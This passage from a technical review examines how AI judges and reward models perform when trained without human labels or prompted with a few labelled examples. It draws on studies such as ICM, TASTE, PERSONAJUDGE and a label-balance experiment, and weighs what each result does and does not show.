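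Llama models trained on these labels did nearly as well as models trained on correct ones, scoring 77.0% against 78.1% at checking mathematics solutions and 90.9% against 92.0% at spotting common misconceptions in TruthfulQA. Shrivastava and colleagues note that leakage may have contributed to the TruthfulQA result. The test closest to ordinary judging used about 2,000 pairs of chatbot responses from the Alpaca dataset. Models trained on the inferred labels scored 68.0%, against 65.5% for those trained on human labels. This shows only that the method beat noisy human labels, since each human training label came from a single annotator, while the test labels were majority votes of four.

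Mistakes in the inferred labels seem to do less damage than random ones. When Wen and colleagues scrambled some labels to make a set equally accurate but less coherent, the new set worked worse. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, found the same when they used inferred labels as prompt examples. On two opinion surveys, coherent labels beat equally accurate incoherent ones by about eight points. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical reason: seeking coherence amounts to choosing the labels with the shortest description under the pretrained model, which guards against fitting noise.

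Wen and colleagues compared ICM, using 5,000 unlabelled pairs, with training on different numbers of human labels, and tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench. On Claude 4 Sonnet, ICM beat training on 512 production-quality human labels by 6% but lost to training on 5,000 human labels. On the older and weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, it beat the 512 labels by 15% and was slightly ahead of the 5,000. Human labels therefore helped the stronger model more, especially on difficult chat and mathematics pairs, where the Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66% and most of the others scored close to chance.

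They also used the label-free reward model to train a chat assistant. On average, it performed as well as an assistant trained with the human-label reward model, doing better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code. However, a reward model built on Claude 4 Opus graded the assistants, so the result shows agreement with another AI evaluator and is not a direct test with people.

### Reading a reward from the model's own probabilities

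Li and colleagues skip labelling and training altogether. Their starting point is inverse reinforcement learning, which observes someone's behaviour and works out what reward would make that behaviour sensible. A language model learns to imitate the people who wrote its training text. Li and colleagues prove that its logits, the raw scores it gives to each possible next token, already solve one version of this problem. The reward for adding token a to the text so far, s, is:

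r(s, a) = α log P(a | s) + V(s) − V(s′)

Here α is a scaling constant, s′ is the text with the new token added, and V summarises all the logits at a given point. Added up over a whole response, the V terms cancel except for the first:

total reward = α log P(response | prompt) + V(prompt)

Two responses to the same prompt share the same V(prompt), so the comparison depends only on which one the model would be more likely to write. This is close to using self-preference as a scoring rule.

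With the same small Qwen model as in the prompting comparison above, the method scored 70.2% on RM-Bench, ahead of every prompted version and level with the best trained reward model in the comparison, which scored 70.1%. It had the usual weaknesses of AI judges, scoring 49% when the wrong answer had the more polished style, 57% on mathematics and 53% on code. The Qwen model had already been tuned to follow instructions.

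The theory gives limited reassurance. It assumes that the people being imitated write nearly optimally for the true reward, which is a generous assumption about internet text. It also bounds the error in the preference probabilities by αHε/2, where H is the response length in tokens and ε is the model's largest error in log-probability. With α = 1 and a 200-token response, the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.01.

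Li and colleagues then used the reward to train a Qwen mathematics model, and its average score on five benchmarks rose from 33.0% to 38.8%. Wen and colleagues caution that Qwen models can improve on such benchmarks even when the rewards are random, so the gain is weak evidence that the reward is good. Li and colleagues also prove that repeating the process would add nothing.

### Training on manufactured mistakes

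Another way to get labels without human labelling is to write a bad answer on purpose. In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) took about 20,000 prompts from real users and had a model answer each one. The model then altered the prompt slightly and answered the altered version. The second answer may be well written, but it answers the wrong question, so it becomes the rejected response.

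The judge, Llama 3 70B, produced up to 15 reasoned verdicts on each pair. Wang and colleagues kept one that picked the intended winner, trained the judge on the kept verdicts, and repeated the process with the improved judge. After five rounds, its RewardBench score rose from 75.4% to 88.3%. The same model scored 85.6% when trained in the same way on a dataset with 10,000 human annotations.

The judge's agreement with people on MT-Bench rose only from 77.8% to 78.9%. Most of the RewardBench gain came from safety and from trick questions, where the score rose from 59% to 84%. Trick questions often pair a correct answer with an attractive one that misses the point, which is the kind of mistake the training data contained. The judge got better at spotting that mistake, but the people who labelled MT-Bench mostly chose between answers on other grounds.

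*Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) extends the method to judges that handle images as well as text, using planted errors for open-ended questions and majority votes for closed ones. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that many such methods still use human-written prompts, a starting model trained with supervision, or a human-designed judging format.

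### When the wanted standard is not the obvious one

All these methods recover only standards that the model already tends to apply. To show this limit, Wen and colleagues pretended to like only poems that mention the sun, and asked for the better poem in each pair without stating this preference. ICM did no better than guessing. One sentence of instruction would have fixed the problem here, but people often can't put their preferences into a sentence.

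More worryingly, label-free methods can judge by a more prominent feature than the one the developer asked for. Canavan and colleagues gave Llama models political statements that had both a truth label and an unrelated left-or-right label. When asked which statements were factually correct, nearly every label-free method sorted them by political leaning. Adding a note that a character agreed with one of two mathematics solutions cut most methods' accuracy by more than 10 points. The methods were also nearly as confident about political value judgements as about arithmetic. These were older models answering without written reasoning, and current ones probably follow the question better. However, a developer without test labels would not notice such a failure.

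Judging without labelled examples is also weaker for groups that the training text covers poorly. Mahbub and colleagues used inferred labels to steer a model towards the opinions of people in different countries. On average, this worked as well as using real survey answers (71.7% against 71.2%). Predictions improved a lot for Turkey and Jordan, but not significantly for Nigeria or Russia, and they got worse for Brazil. With a weak 7-billion-parameter model, the inferred examples made results worse on three of four datasets.

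### LLMAdBench: a preference that prompting misses

Advertising inside chatbot answers is so new that models' training data can contain little about how people prefer it to be done. Ai and colleagues took 258 real conversations and placed a matching advertisement at one of four points: before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it. People compared the placements two at a time, once with the advertisement marked as sponsored and once without. For each pair, they answered six questions, including which version read more smoothly, which advertisement they would be more likely to click and which version they preferred overall. They could choose either version or call a tie, and they made 18,576 judgments in total.

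Ai and colleagues then compared the eight leading models as zero-shot judges with a small model, Qwen3-8B, before and after it was trained on the human judgments. Random guessing among the three labels would be right about 33% of the time.

| Judge | Marked as sponsored | Not marked |
|---|---|---|
| Best single zero-shot judge | 48.1% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 50.3% (GPT-5.4) |
| Majority vote of all eight | 47.9% | 50.4% |
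| Qwen3-8B before training | 40.3% | 36.5% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 50.5% | 55.8% |

Voting didn't help, partly because the judges made the same mistake about where people prefer advertisements. With one exception in one condition, every judge favoured the very end of the answer. People also favoured the end when the advertisement was marked as sponsored, but when it wasn't, they preferred it late in the answer rather than at the very end. Even when the judges' top choice matched people's, they favoured it too strongly. In a model fitted to the choices, where the four positions' scores add up to 1, the end position for marked advertisements scored 0.36 for people and 0.85 for Claude Opus 4.6.

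The trained judge's advantage is narrower than the table suggests because, at least against GPT-5.4, it came mainly from recognising when these readers had no preference. With unmarked advertisements, the trained judge recognised 53% of ties and GPT-5.4 only 3%, even though the prompt told the zero-shot judges to answer "tie" when unsure. When the readers did choose a side, GPT-5.4 matched them more often than the trained judge did.

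That took roughly 7,400 human judgments in each condition, so it doesn't suit someone with a small budget. The test judgments also come from only about 52 conversations, which makes the 2.4-point lead on marked advertisements less certain than the number of judgments suggests. The zero-shot judges might have done better if the prompt had allowed step-by-step reasoning. Ai and colleagues don't report a human ceiling, only that the average ranking of the four positions is very stable when they split the data in half.

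Swapping the order of the options needs no labels, but it only partly revealed where the judge disagreed with people. On marked advertisements, GPT-5.4 changed 52% of its verdicts about which advertisement people would click when the order was swapped, and it matched people on 37.5% of them. When it judged which version kept the answer more useful, it changed only 14% of its verdicts but still matched people only 39% of the time.

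## When labelled examples in the prompt help and when they do not

The quickest way to use a few labelled examples is to put them in the judge's prompt, where a developer can swap them in minutes. Such examples have raised the judge's agreement with people by several points on some tasks and lowered it on others, sometimes for the same model.

One plausible explanation is that labelled examples help when they show a standard the judge can't already apply, and otherwise have little effect or make its judgments worse. Two labelled summaries add nothing for a judge that can already recognise a good summary, and the extra text may interfere with its judgments. But if the labellers have unusual tastes, the examples may be the only way to convey those tastes to the judge.

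Even then, a few examples contain little information. The label on a preference pair has two possible values, so it carries at most one bit, enough to halve a list of candidate standards. If the label matches the true standard with probability q, the limit is:

information = 1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) bits

This gives 1 bit for labels that are always right, 0.28 bits for labels that are right 80% of the time, and 0 bits at 50%. Picking out one of 16 equally likely standards takes at least four perfect labels, or roughly 15 that are right 80% of the time. Real examples usually provide less information than this limit, because most of the candidate standards would give many pairs the same label.

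### Summaries, helpfulness and harmlessness

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They wanted to replace human preference labels with labels from PaLM 2, a Google model released in 2023, so they first looked for the prompt that made its labels agree most with people's. They used pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, and pairs of chatbot replies that people had labelled for either helpfulness or harmlessness. Each task had 3,000 to 4,000 test pairs, and PaLM 2 judged every pair in both orders. They hand-picked the demonstrations to cover a range of topics.

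| Prompt | Examples | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short instructions | 0 | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| | 1 | 76.0% | 67.1% | 71.7% |
| | 2 | 75.7% | 66.8% | 72.1% |
| Detailed instructions | 0 | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| | 1 | 76.2% | 67.6% | 71.5% |
| | 2 | 76.3% | 67.3% | 71.6% |
| | 8 | 69.8% | – | – |
| Detailed, with written reasoning | 0 | 78.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% |
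| | 1 | 77.4% | 67.4% | 69.9% |
| | 2 | 76.8% | 67.4% | 69.2% |

With short instructions, agreement on summaries and helpfulness fell steadily as examples were added, but only by 0.4 and 1.0 points. If two prompts differ in correctness on 5% of pairs, a test of this size can reliably detect only differences of about 1.1 points or more, so these falls could be chance. The 2.7-point rise on harmlessness and the drop to 69.8% with eight examples are less likely to be chance.

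Lee and colleagues tried ten randomly chosen single examples on summaries, and the best only equalled the 76.1% that the judge scored with none, so bad luck in choosing examples doesn't explain the lack of a gain. They suggest that the model already understood summaries and helpfulness well enough. Its agreement with people on summaries was close to the 73% to 77% at which people agree with one another on that dataset. However, the test included only pairs on which the annotator was confident, and people probably agree more often on those.

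The harmlessness result fits the hypothesis less well. Two examples added 2.7 points with short instructions and 1.5 with detailed ones, but subtracted 0.9 points when the judge also wrote out its reasoning. Detailed instructions and reasoning may have provided some of the help that the examples would otherwise have given. The examples in the reasoning prompts also included sample explanations, which may have led the model to imitate arguments that didn't suit the new pair.

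Lee and colleagues tried eight examples on only one task with one set of instructions. The prompt fitted within the model's input limit, so truncation didn't cause the drop. Current models handle long prompts much better, so the size of that drop is a poor guide to how they would behave. The choice of model also mattered far more than adding one or two examples. On summaries, agreement was 62.7% with the smallest PaLM 2 and 78.0% with the largest.

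### A missing standard or missing work

Sometimes a judge knows the standard and still gets the answer wrong, because applying the standard takes work. Jayarao and colleagues tested demonstrations, rubrics and written reasoning on the same RewardBench categories, which makes it possible to separate the two problems. These are the results for their 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 judge:

| Category | Plain prompt | Seven examples | Rubric | Written reasoning |
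|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 95.1% | 94.3% | 93.2% | 96.1% |
| Trick questions | 60.1% | 69.4% | 68.9% | 78.8% |
| Safety | 84.2% | 91.7% | 95.3% | 87.7% |
| Reasoning tasks | 77.1% | 79.2% | 78.5% | 96.1% |
| Average | 79.1% | 83.6% | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| Computation (plain prompt = 1) | 1 | 8.2 | 1.3 | 1.8 |

Judging safety depends on the developer's policy about which requests a chatbot should refuse and which it should answer even though they sound dangerous. Examples reveal that policy, and a rubric can state it outright, but thinking for longer doesn't reveal it. On mathematics and code, the judge doesn't need examples to establish that a correct answer is better than an incorrect one. It needs to check the answers, and seven solved cases about other problems don't show whether these answers are correct.

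The contrast is even clearer for the 1.7-billion-parameter judge. On safety, seven examples raised its accuracy from 71.6% to 79.8%, while written reasoning left it at 71.7%. On reasoning tasks, the examples raised it only from 65.8% to 66.1%, while written reasoning raised it to 86.9%. Trick questions probably involve both problems, since the judge has to know that an attractive answer should lose if it answers the wrong question, and then notice that it does.

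Ordinary chat is the clearest case of a standard the model has already learned. The 4-billion-parameter judge scored 95% without examples, and adding any number of them lowered its score slightly. The smaller judges gained a few points on chat, perhaps because they had learned less about what the task required. On safety, seven examples raised the score of the smallest judge, which has 0.6 billion parameters, by ten points, while the rubric lowered it by four. A weak model may be better at imitating solved cases than at applying a page of rules.

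Most of the benefit came from the first few examples. Three examples brought the 4-billion-parameter judge's average to 82.2% with 3.7 times the computation of the plain prompt, and four more added only 1.4 points. The rubric did slightly better than seven examples and used much less computation, though someone had to write it with the right answers in mind.

Jayarao and colleagues didn't combine examples with written reasoning, though many developers would now run a judge that way. Examples might still improve judgments of safety when the judge reasons in writing, because reasoning alone did little there. But in Lee and colleagues' test, the gain from examples on harmlessness disappeared once the judge reasoned in writing.

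### Examples that steady the scores

Examples can also help without teaching a new standard. A judge that marks answers out of ten may use a different threshold for a 7 each time, and marked examples give it something to compare with.

Song, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help LLMs as Evaluators?*, tested this with far more examples than usual. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, mark another model's answers to school mathematics problems. With no examples, nearly half the marks differed between two runs. Song and colleagues then put up to 128 marked answers in the prompt and tested the judge on 200 problems. The marks became more consistent with more examples. Adding problems and answers without their marks made almost no difference.

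GPT-4o had produced all the example marks and explanations itself in an earlier run. The examples contained no human judgement, so the improvement can't have come from learning what people want. GPT-4o also judged the explanations it wrote with many examples better than those it wrote with none, even after Song and colleagues corrected for the order and the letter assigned to each one. But GPT-4o was judging its own work, and the experiment didn't measure whether the marks came closer to the correct answers or to human marks.

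Upadhyay, Kamalloo and Lin (2024), in *LLMs Can Patch Up Missing Relevance Judgments in Evaluation*, asked models to grade how well a passage answers a search query, from 0 for an unrelated passage to 3 for one that contains the exact answer. The instructions defined each grade, and the few-shot version added two examples of each, eight in total. The researchers deleted 10% to 90% of the human labels on relevant passages, had a model fill the gaps, and checked whether this changed the ranking of 36 sets of search results.

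On average, the judge did about as well without examples as with them, but without them its results varied much more across three trials. Kendall's τ, which measures how similar two rankings are and equals 1 when their order is identical, fell below 0.8 in some of the zero-shot trials. Ranking whole systems can hide errors on individual passages, because those errors can cancel out. Still, the result makes sense if the written grades already conveyed the standard and the examples mainly made the judge apply it more consistently.

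What one person wants from one query is harder to describe in general instructions. According to *LLMs as Assessors* (Saha, Mitra and Dutta, 2026), McKechnie and colleagues compared seven ways to choose examples for a small Llama model and recommended using many examples from the same query as the passage being judged. Such examples show what counts as relevant to that request, which is consistent with the hypothesis. Saha and colleagues object that labelling examples for every query is impractical in a large collection.

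### How TASTE got its labels

Public text contains plenty of advice on summaries, safe chatbot behaviour and relevant search results, but it is a less reliable guide to which of two new research ideas a particular expert would prefer. *TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton, presents a test of such preferences built from AI safety research proposals.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety assessed the proposals, with four assigned to each question. They first worked alone, scoring each proposal from 1 to 5, writing comments and rating their own confidence. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

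The raw labels were nearly useless. Before the discussions, a researcher's preferences between proposals for the same question matched those of researchers outside the pair only 53% of the time. After the discussions, preferences held with strong confidence matched 68% of the time. No other combination of confidence and stage exceeded 59%.

For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs where one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They also used each proposal in at most ten pairs. This left 92 pairs from 50 proposals. In 74 of those pairs, the two proposals answered different research questions.

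They estimate human accuracy on these pairs at 77%. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals, so they drew one score for each proposal from researchers who hadn't discussed it with the labeller, and checked whether the higher score matched the label. The estimate uses 85 pairs because the other seven produced ties. A summary of the benchmark also gives a more conventional figure of 83%, which covers only the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals. The 77% estimate also varied from 70% to 82% depending on which surplus pairs they removed to meet the limit of ten pairs per proposal.

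These labels took about 90 hours of expert time in total, or nearly an hour for each pair in the benchmark. For every five questions, each researcher spent 90 minutes reading and 60 minutes in discussion, which is still only ten minutes per proposal. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* argued that this is too little time to form a considered opinion, and that the test was also unfair to the models, which used few tokens and had no web search.

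The recorded discussions suggest what a judge could learn from examples. About 21% of disagreements arose because researchers weighted importance, practicality and novelty differently, and a judge might infer those weights from past scores. Another 23% came from different expectations about the world, such as how well a technique would work in new settings. Past scores are much less useful for predicting whether a new proposal will work. In a further 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal.

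### TASTE with and without examples

Baig and colleagues asked each model to predict which proposal a particular researcher had scored higher. They gave the model either no further guidance, the rubric written for the human researchers, a record of past assessments, or both the rubric and the record.

The record was much longer than the usual handful of demonstrations. It covered 30 of the 45 questions. For every assessment that a researcher had made with medium or strong confidence, it included the full text of all three proposals. The assessments included scores, rankings and comments from before and after the discussions. Baig and colleagues tested the models on pairs from the other 15 questions, and repeated this with three different splits to cover all 92 pairs.

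| Model | No guidance | Rubric | Examples | Rubric and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 46% | 60% | 54% | 59% |
| Opus 5 | 46% | 51% | 35% | 41% |
| Opus 4.8 | 40% | 55% | 49% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46% | 48% | 53% | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 58% | 59% | 65% | 66% |
| Average of all 19 models | 47% | 52% | 54% | 55% |

With no guidance, the average model did no better than chance, so these judges evidently didn't know the standard or couldn't apply it. Examples alone improved 17 of the 19 models, and the average gain across all 19 was 6.5 points. The hypothesis predicts this improvement, but it is small compared with the 30-point gap between the average model and the human estimate.

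The rubric is a fairer baseline, because a developer can write instructions without labelling any cases. Adding examples to the rubric raised the average by about three points. Twelve models improved, six got worse and one stayed the same. The best result in any condition was Kimi K3's 66%, which is 11 points below the human estimate.

The test is too small to show which individual models benefited from the examples. Each score has a margin of error of about ±10 points. If adding examples switched 30% of a model's answers between right and wrong, a test of 92 pairs could reliably detect only gains of about 16 points or more. Kimi K3's seven-point gain over the rubric and Fable 5's one-point loss could both be noise.

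The overlap between pairs makes this worse. Four proposals appear in ten pairs each, so judging just one of them differently could raise or lower a model's score by up to 11 points. Averaging over 19 models doesn't remove this problem, because all were tested on the same pairs and may have misjudged the same proposal.

Opus 5's score of 35% with examples alone is far enough below 50% to suggest that the examples misled it. A few such results should occur by chance among 76 scores, but another comparison also suggests that examples hurt this model. When Baig and colleagues gave Opus 5 the rubric and asked for its own opinion, it scored 62%. It scored 51% when asked to predict the researcher's opinion, and 41% when it also had the researchers' past assessments.

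Newer models weren't consistently better. With the rubric alone, Fable 5 and Kimi K3, released in June and July 2026, had the two best scores. But Opus 5, also from July, scored 51%, slightly below the 54% of Opus 4.5 from November 2025.

### What the models took from the examples

The models wrote about 100 words to explain each prediction. With examples in the prompt, they often used crude rules about which techniques a researcher liked. In one case, a model described researcher R1 as a cautious scorer who usually gave a 3, marked down projects that relied on synthetic data, and saved the occasional 4 for concrete security measurements or work on training models. It then matched the two new proposals to this profile, with little assessment of whether either project was worth doing.

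Baig and colleagues regard this as overfitting and used the rubric without examples for their main results. But the models were partly following their instructions, which were to predict a named researcher's taste instead of using their own. R1 supplied 38 of the 92 labels, and three researchers together supplied 79, so learning R1's habits could raise a model's score on TASTE without making it better at judging proposals for someone else.

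The models' predictions failed to use some relevant information. When Baig and colleagues asked the models which proposal in each pair was more novel, their answers tracked the researchers' preferences well but didn't correlate with the models' own predictions. The predictions instead followed the models' judgments of importance, which were a weaker guide to the researchers' choices. Similarly, Cao and colleagues found that zero-shot judges often agreed about the attributes of two responses but weighed them differently. In principle, examples are well suited to correcting these weights, but even a record covering 30 questions didn't do so reliably.

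Instructions didn't always work either. The judges' rubric included an instruction not to focus on how well a proposal answered the research question. When both proposals addressed the same question, 42% of the models' explanations still relied mainly on how well the proposals answered it, compared with 5% when the questions differed. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models by 17 points on average, although there were only 18 such pairs. If a judge keeps using irrelevant information, removing it from the prompt may work better than adding a rule or an example.

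Some of the difficulty again came from too little reasoning. With the rubric and no examples, Fable 5 scored 48% at its lowest reasoning setting and 60% at its highest. It was the only one of the five models in the table that improved with more reasoning both when comparing proposals and when scoring them one at a time.

### Predicting one person's verdicts

TASTE mixes individual taste with the difficulty of judging research. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested individual taste on an easier task. Thirty-two trained annotators compared chatbot replies for helpfulness or harmlessness, with 21 people on each task. Each person judged 100 pairs per task and could prefer either reply or answer "neutral". The researchers drew examples for the judge from 40 of those judgments and tested it on the other 60.

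The judge first predicted whether the person had a preference and, if so, which reply they preferred. The four models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, were older than most of those in TASTE. Random guessing among the three answers would be right 33% of the time.

| Examples from the same person | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| 1 | 44.4% | 49.1% |
| 2 | 47.2% | 51.1% |
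| 4 | 50.0% | 51.9% |
| 8 | 50.3% | 51.9% |

One labelled example was slightly worse than none, and four gave nearly all the benefit. Eight examples added about five points on harmlessness and two on helpfulness.

These figures average over several kinds of example, which affected accuracy differently. Some examples contained only the person's verdict. Others added a log of what the person clicked on and how long they spent reading, which lowered accuracy by 3.2 points on harmlessness and 0.9 on helpfulness. A third version added the person's spoken reasons, recorded as they watched a replay of their own session. The reasons raised accuracy from 48.9% to 50.5% on harmlessness and from 50.1% to 53.7% on helpfulness.

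That is probably because a reason can state the criterion, which the judge would otherwise have to infer from verdicts that could fit many criteria. Reasons took about five times as long per item to collect as the click logs. Someone with a small budget may still do better to collect reasons for four cases than verdicts alone for eight, because the last four examples added so little.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight examples and reasons did best overall, scoring 58.1% on harmlessness and 55.8% on helpfulness, which was 9.9 and 5.8 points higher than with no examples. He and colleagues picked this setup after comparing many on the same test items, so the advantage would probably shrink on new items.

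To check whether the judge was learning about the person or just benefiting from seeing solved cases, He and colleagues replaced the examples with ones from other annotators. Accuracy fell from 47.7% to 45.0% on harmlessness and from 51.5% to 47.1% on helpfulness. The judge did no better with other people's examples than with none, although the comparison isn't exact because this test covered only pairs that at least two people had judged. This is the most direct evidence for the hypothesis, since the two sets of examples had the same format and length and differed mainly in whose standard they reflected.

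The judge still learned little about each person. On average, it did no better than a rule that ignores the replies and always gives the person's most frequent answer. It scored 1.9 points lower on harmlessness and 4.2 points higher on helpfulness, but neither difference was statistically significant. This may be partly because He and colleagues balanced the examples between neutral answers and preferences where they could, which hid how often each person really answered "neutral".

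He and colleagues also looked at the cases where a person disagreed with the majority, about a fifth of the total. The judge matched the person's answer in 36.7% of these cases on harmlessness and 36.0% on helpfulness. They point out that predicting the majority answer would get all of them wrong. But random guessing would get 33% right, so the judge's success is modest at best.

The judge was least accurate for people who often disagreed with the other annotators, even though their examples should have been the most informative. Some may have had consistent but unusual standards, while others may have been erratic. He and colleagues didn't ask anyone to judge the same pairs again, so there is no way to tell these groups apart or to know how predictable any annotator could be.

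### How far the hypothesis survives

There is fairly good evidence that examples add little when the judge has already learned the standard. They did not help PaLM 2 on summaries or the larger Qwen judge on ordinary chat, and examples labelled by other people did not help predict an annotator's judgements. Whether examples do harm is less certain. Most of the losses are within the margin of error, and the one large loss on a standard the judge had already learned came from a 2023 model given eight examples.

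Whether examples help with an unknown standard also seems to depend on how simple the standard is. The largest gains came on safety, where a simple policy settles many cases and a few examples can reveal it. Research taste and personal preference are just as unfamiliar to a judge, but they involve many considerations, and the labels are noisy. A few examples therefore fit many different standards, and the judge may adopt a crude one, as the models in TASTE did with R1.

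Examples also help less when a rubric or written reasoning in the prompt already supplies the information they would provide. Comparing examples with a bare prompt therefore exaggerates their value, and developers should instead compare them with the best instructions available.

In TASTE, adding examples to the rubric produced a gain of three points. Confirming a gain that small takes hundreds of test labels or more, usually far more than the number of examples in the prompt. With a small labelling budget, a developer can tell whether examples reveal a simple rule the judge was missing, but not whether they slightly improve a judge that already has good instructions.

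## Choosing, balancing and ordering the examples

Labelled examples in a prompt show the judge what standard to apply, but the mix of labels can also bias its verdicts. If three of four examples are labelled "Yes", the judge may lean towards "Yes" on the next case, whatever that case contains. Changing the examples can therefore change the verdicts without adding any information about what people want.

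### How labels in the prompt shift a verdict

Take a judge that accepts an answer ("Yes") or rejects it ("No"). The log-odds of "Yes" is log(P(Yes) / P(No)), and the judge accepts when this is above zero. By Bayes' rule it has two parts:

log-odds of "Yes" = prior log-odds + evidence from the answer

If a judge takes its prior from the labels in the prompt, skewed labels can change its verdicts on borderline answers but not on clear ones. Two "Yes" labels out of four give a prior log-odds of 0, and three out of four give log 3, or 1.10. An answer that looks twice as likely to be wrong as right contributes log(1/2), or −0.69. With balanced labels, the probability of "Yes" is 33%, and the judge rejects the answer. With three "Yes" labels, the log-odds rise to 0.41 and the probability to 60%, so the judge accepts it. For an answer that looks nine times as likely to be wrong as right, the probability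 rises only from 10% to 25%, and the judge still rejects it.

Real judges don't follow label counts this exactly. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) models the shift in log-odds from N examples as γN^(1−α), where γ and α are constants fitted to the language model. If α is 0.5, four examples produce only twice the shift of one.

Some examples also shift a model's predictions more than others. In *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning*, Tan, Hou and colleagues (2025) measured each label's surprise as −log of the probability the model had given it. A "Yes" given a probability of 90% has a surprise of 0.11, and one given 10% has a surprise of 2.30. When they added single examples to a fixed prompt on four classification tasks, labels with higher surprise were associated with larger shifts towards those labels.

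### The label-balance study

In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) tested how a judge's examples affect its verdicts. A video model answered questions about short clips, and Llama-3.1-8B compared each answer with a reference answer and returned "Yes" or "No". The researchers used the same 200 answers from each of two datasets throughout and changed only the judge's four examples. Two people labelled every answer, agreeing on 85% in one dataset and 86% in the other, and Claude Opus 4.7 settled the disagreements.

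| "Yes" labels in the prompt | NExT-QA: accepted | False accepts / false rejects | MSVD-QA: accepted | False accepts / false rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 58.0% | 33 / 30 | 64.0% | 31 / 30 |
| 2 of 4 (set A) | 55.5% | 40 / 42 | 61.5% | 35 / 39 |
| 2 of 4 (set B) | 55.0% | 33 / 36 | 66.0% | 32 / 27 |
| 3 of 4 | 86.0% | 66 / 7 | 83.0% | 52 / 13 |
| Human labels | 56.5% | – | 63.5% | – |

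With three "Yes" labels, the judge accepted far more answers than people did, but its rate of agreement with people barely showed this. The error counts for NExT-QA imply 63.5% agreement for the skewed prompt, within the 59% to 68.5% range of the other three. The skewed prompt produced more false accepts and fewer false rejects, which left agreement much the same but inflated the acceptance rate. On the full test sets, that rate would have served as the video model's accuracy, and the skewed prompt raised it by 27 points on NExT-QA and 16 on MSVD-QA.

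The log-odds calculation predicts an equal fall in acceptance from three "No" labels, but this didn't happen. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leaned towards accepting, so the "No" labels only cancelled that lean. Their figures give this little support, because with balanced labels the judge accepted slightly fewer NExT-QA answers than people did. Another possibility is that many answers lay just below the threshold and few just above it. They didn't record the log-odds, which would have helped to distinguish the two explanations.

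The study tested only one skewed set in each direction, and it used the same sets on both datasets. The set with three "Yes" labels also had two questions about the order of events, while the others had one. Ahmad and colleagues think this mattered little, because acceptance differed by only about 9 points between question types. They also point out that prompts with a single "Yes" example led to more acceptances than prompts with a single "No" example, by 5 points on NExT-QA and 7 on MSVD-QA. That comparison used two examples of each kind, and on NExT-QA one of the "Yes" examples led to slightly fewer acceptances than one of the "No" examples.

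The judge was also small and agreed poorly with the human labels, with a kappa between 0.17 and 0.36, compared with about 0.69 between the two people. A stronger judge would probably shift less. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of language models, found that the most common label in a four-example prompt had less influence on larger and instruction-tuned models.

### Variation between draws

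A second experiment by Ahmad and colleagues shows how much results depend on which example a developer picks. They drew five single examples at random and ran the full NExT-QA test with each. Acceptance was 55.1% with no examples and ranged from 53.1% to 71.2% with one, a spread of 18 points. A developer who tried only the best example would have reported a gain of 16 points. The average gain was 5.9 points, but five draws are too few to distinguish that from zero. On MSVD-QA the spread was 14 points, and the average was about 3 points below the zero-shot result.

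Some of this variation came from the video model, which also saw the examples in this experiment and wrote longer answers when the examples had longer answers. The spread also shrank with more examples. Excluding the set with three "Yes" labels, the four-example prompts differed by only 4 points on NExT-QA and 2 on MSVD-QA. At the spreads measured on NExT-QA, estimating the average to within ±3 points would take about 20 draws of one example or about two draws of four examples.

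### Random, fixed or retrieved examples

Random choice is common in practice. LangChain's *How to improve your evaluator with few-shot examples* describes a widely used evaluation tool in which people correct the judge's scores. By default, the tool puts five of these corrections in the prompt, chosen at random if there are more. The main alternative is retrieval, in which software finds the labelled examples most similar to each new case, so every case gets its own prompt.

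*Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared these choices on sorting political texts into categories with written definitions, a task close to judging with a rubric. It measured weighted F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines missed cases and false alarms across categories. For Mistral-7B, adding the 20 nearest examples to the definitions raised F1 from 0.55 to 0.77 on reports of political violence, and adding the 8 nearest raised it from 0.40 to 0.55 on sentences from party manifestos. Adding random examples lowered F1 in all 12 comparisons across two models and three datasets. Retrieving two examples from every category did worse than retrieving the nearest ones overall, even though it put 98 manifesto examples in the prompt instead of 8.

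Giving each text the most common label among its retrieved neighbours, without using a language model, achieved 74% to 93% of the gain. When examples closely resemble the new case, their labels are evidence about it. This explains why imbalance did no harm here, even though the most common label made up 53% to 76% of the retrieved examples on average. The video study used the same four examples for every question, so their labels were not evidence about any particular answer.

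Retrieving similar labelled examples should help a judge most when similar cases tend to get the same verdict, as with recurring kinds of policy violation. It should help less with preference pairs, because if the order of responses is random, the first response winning on a similar prompt is no evidence that the first will win on the current prompt. The examples can then help only by showing why one response won.

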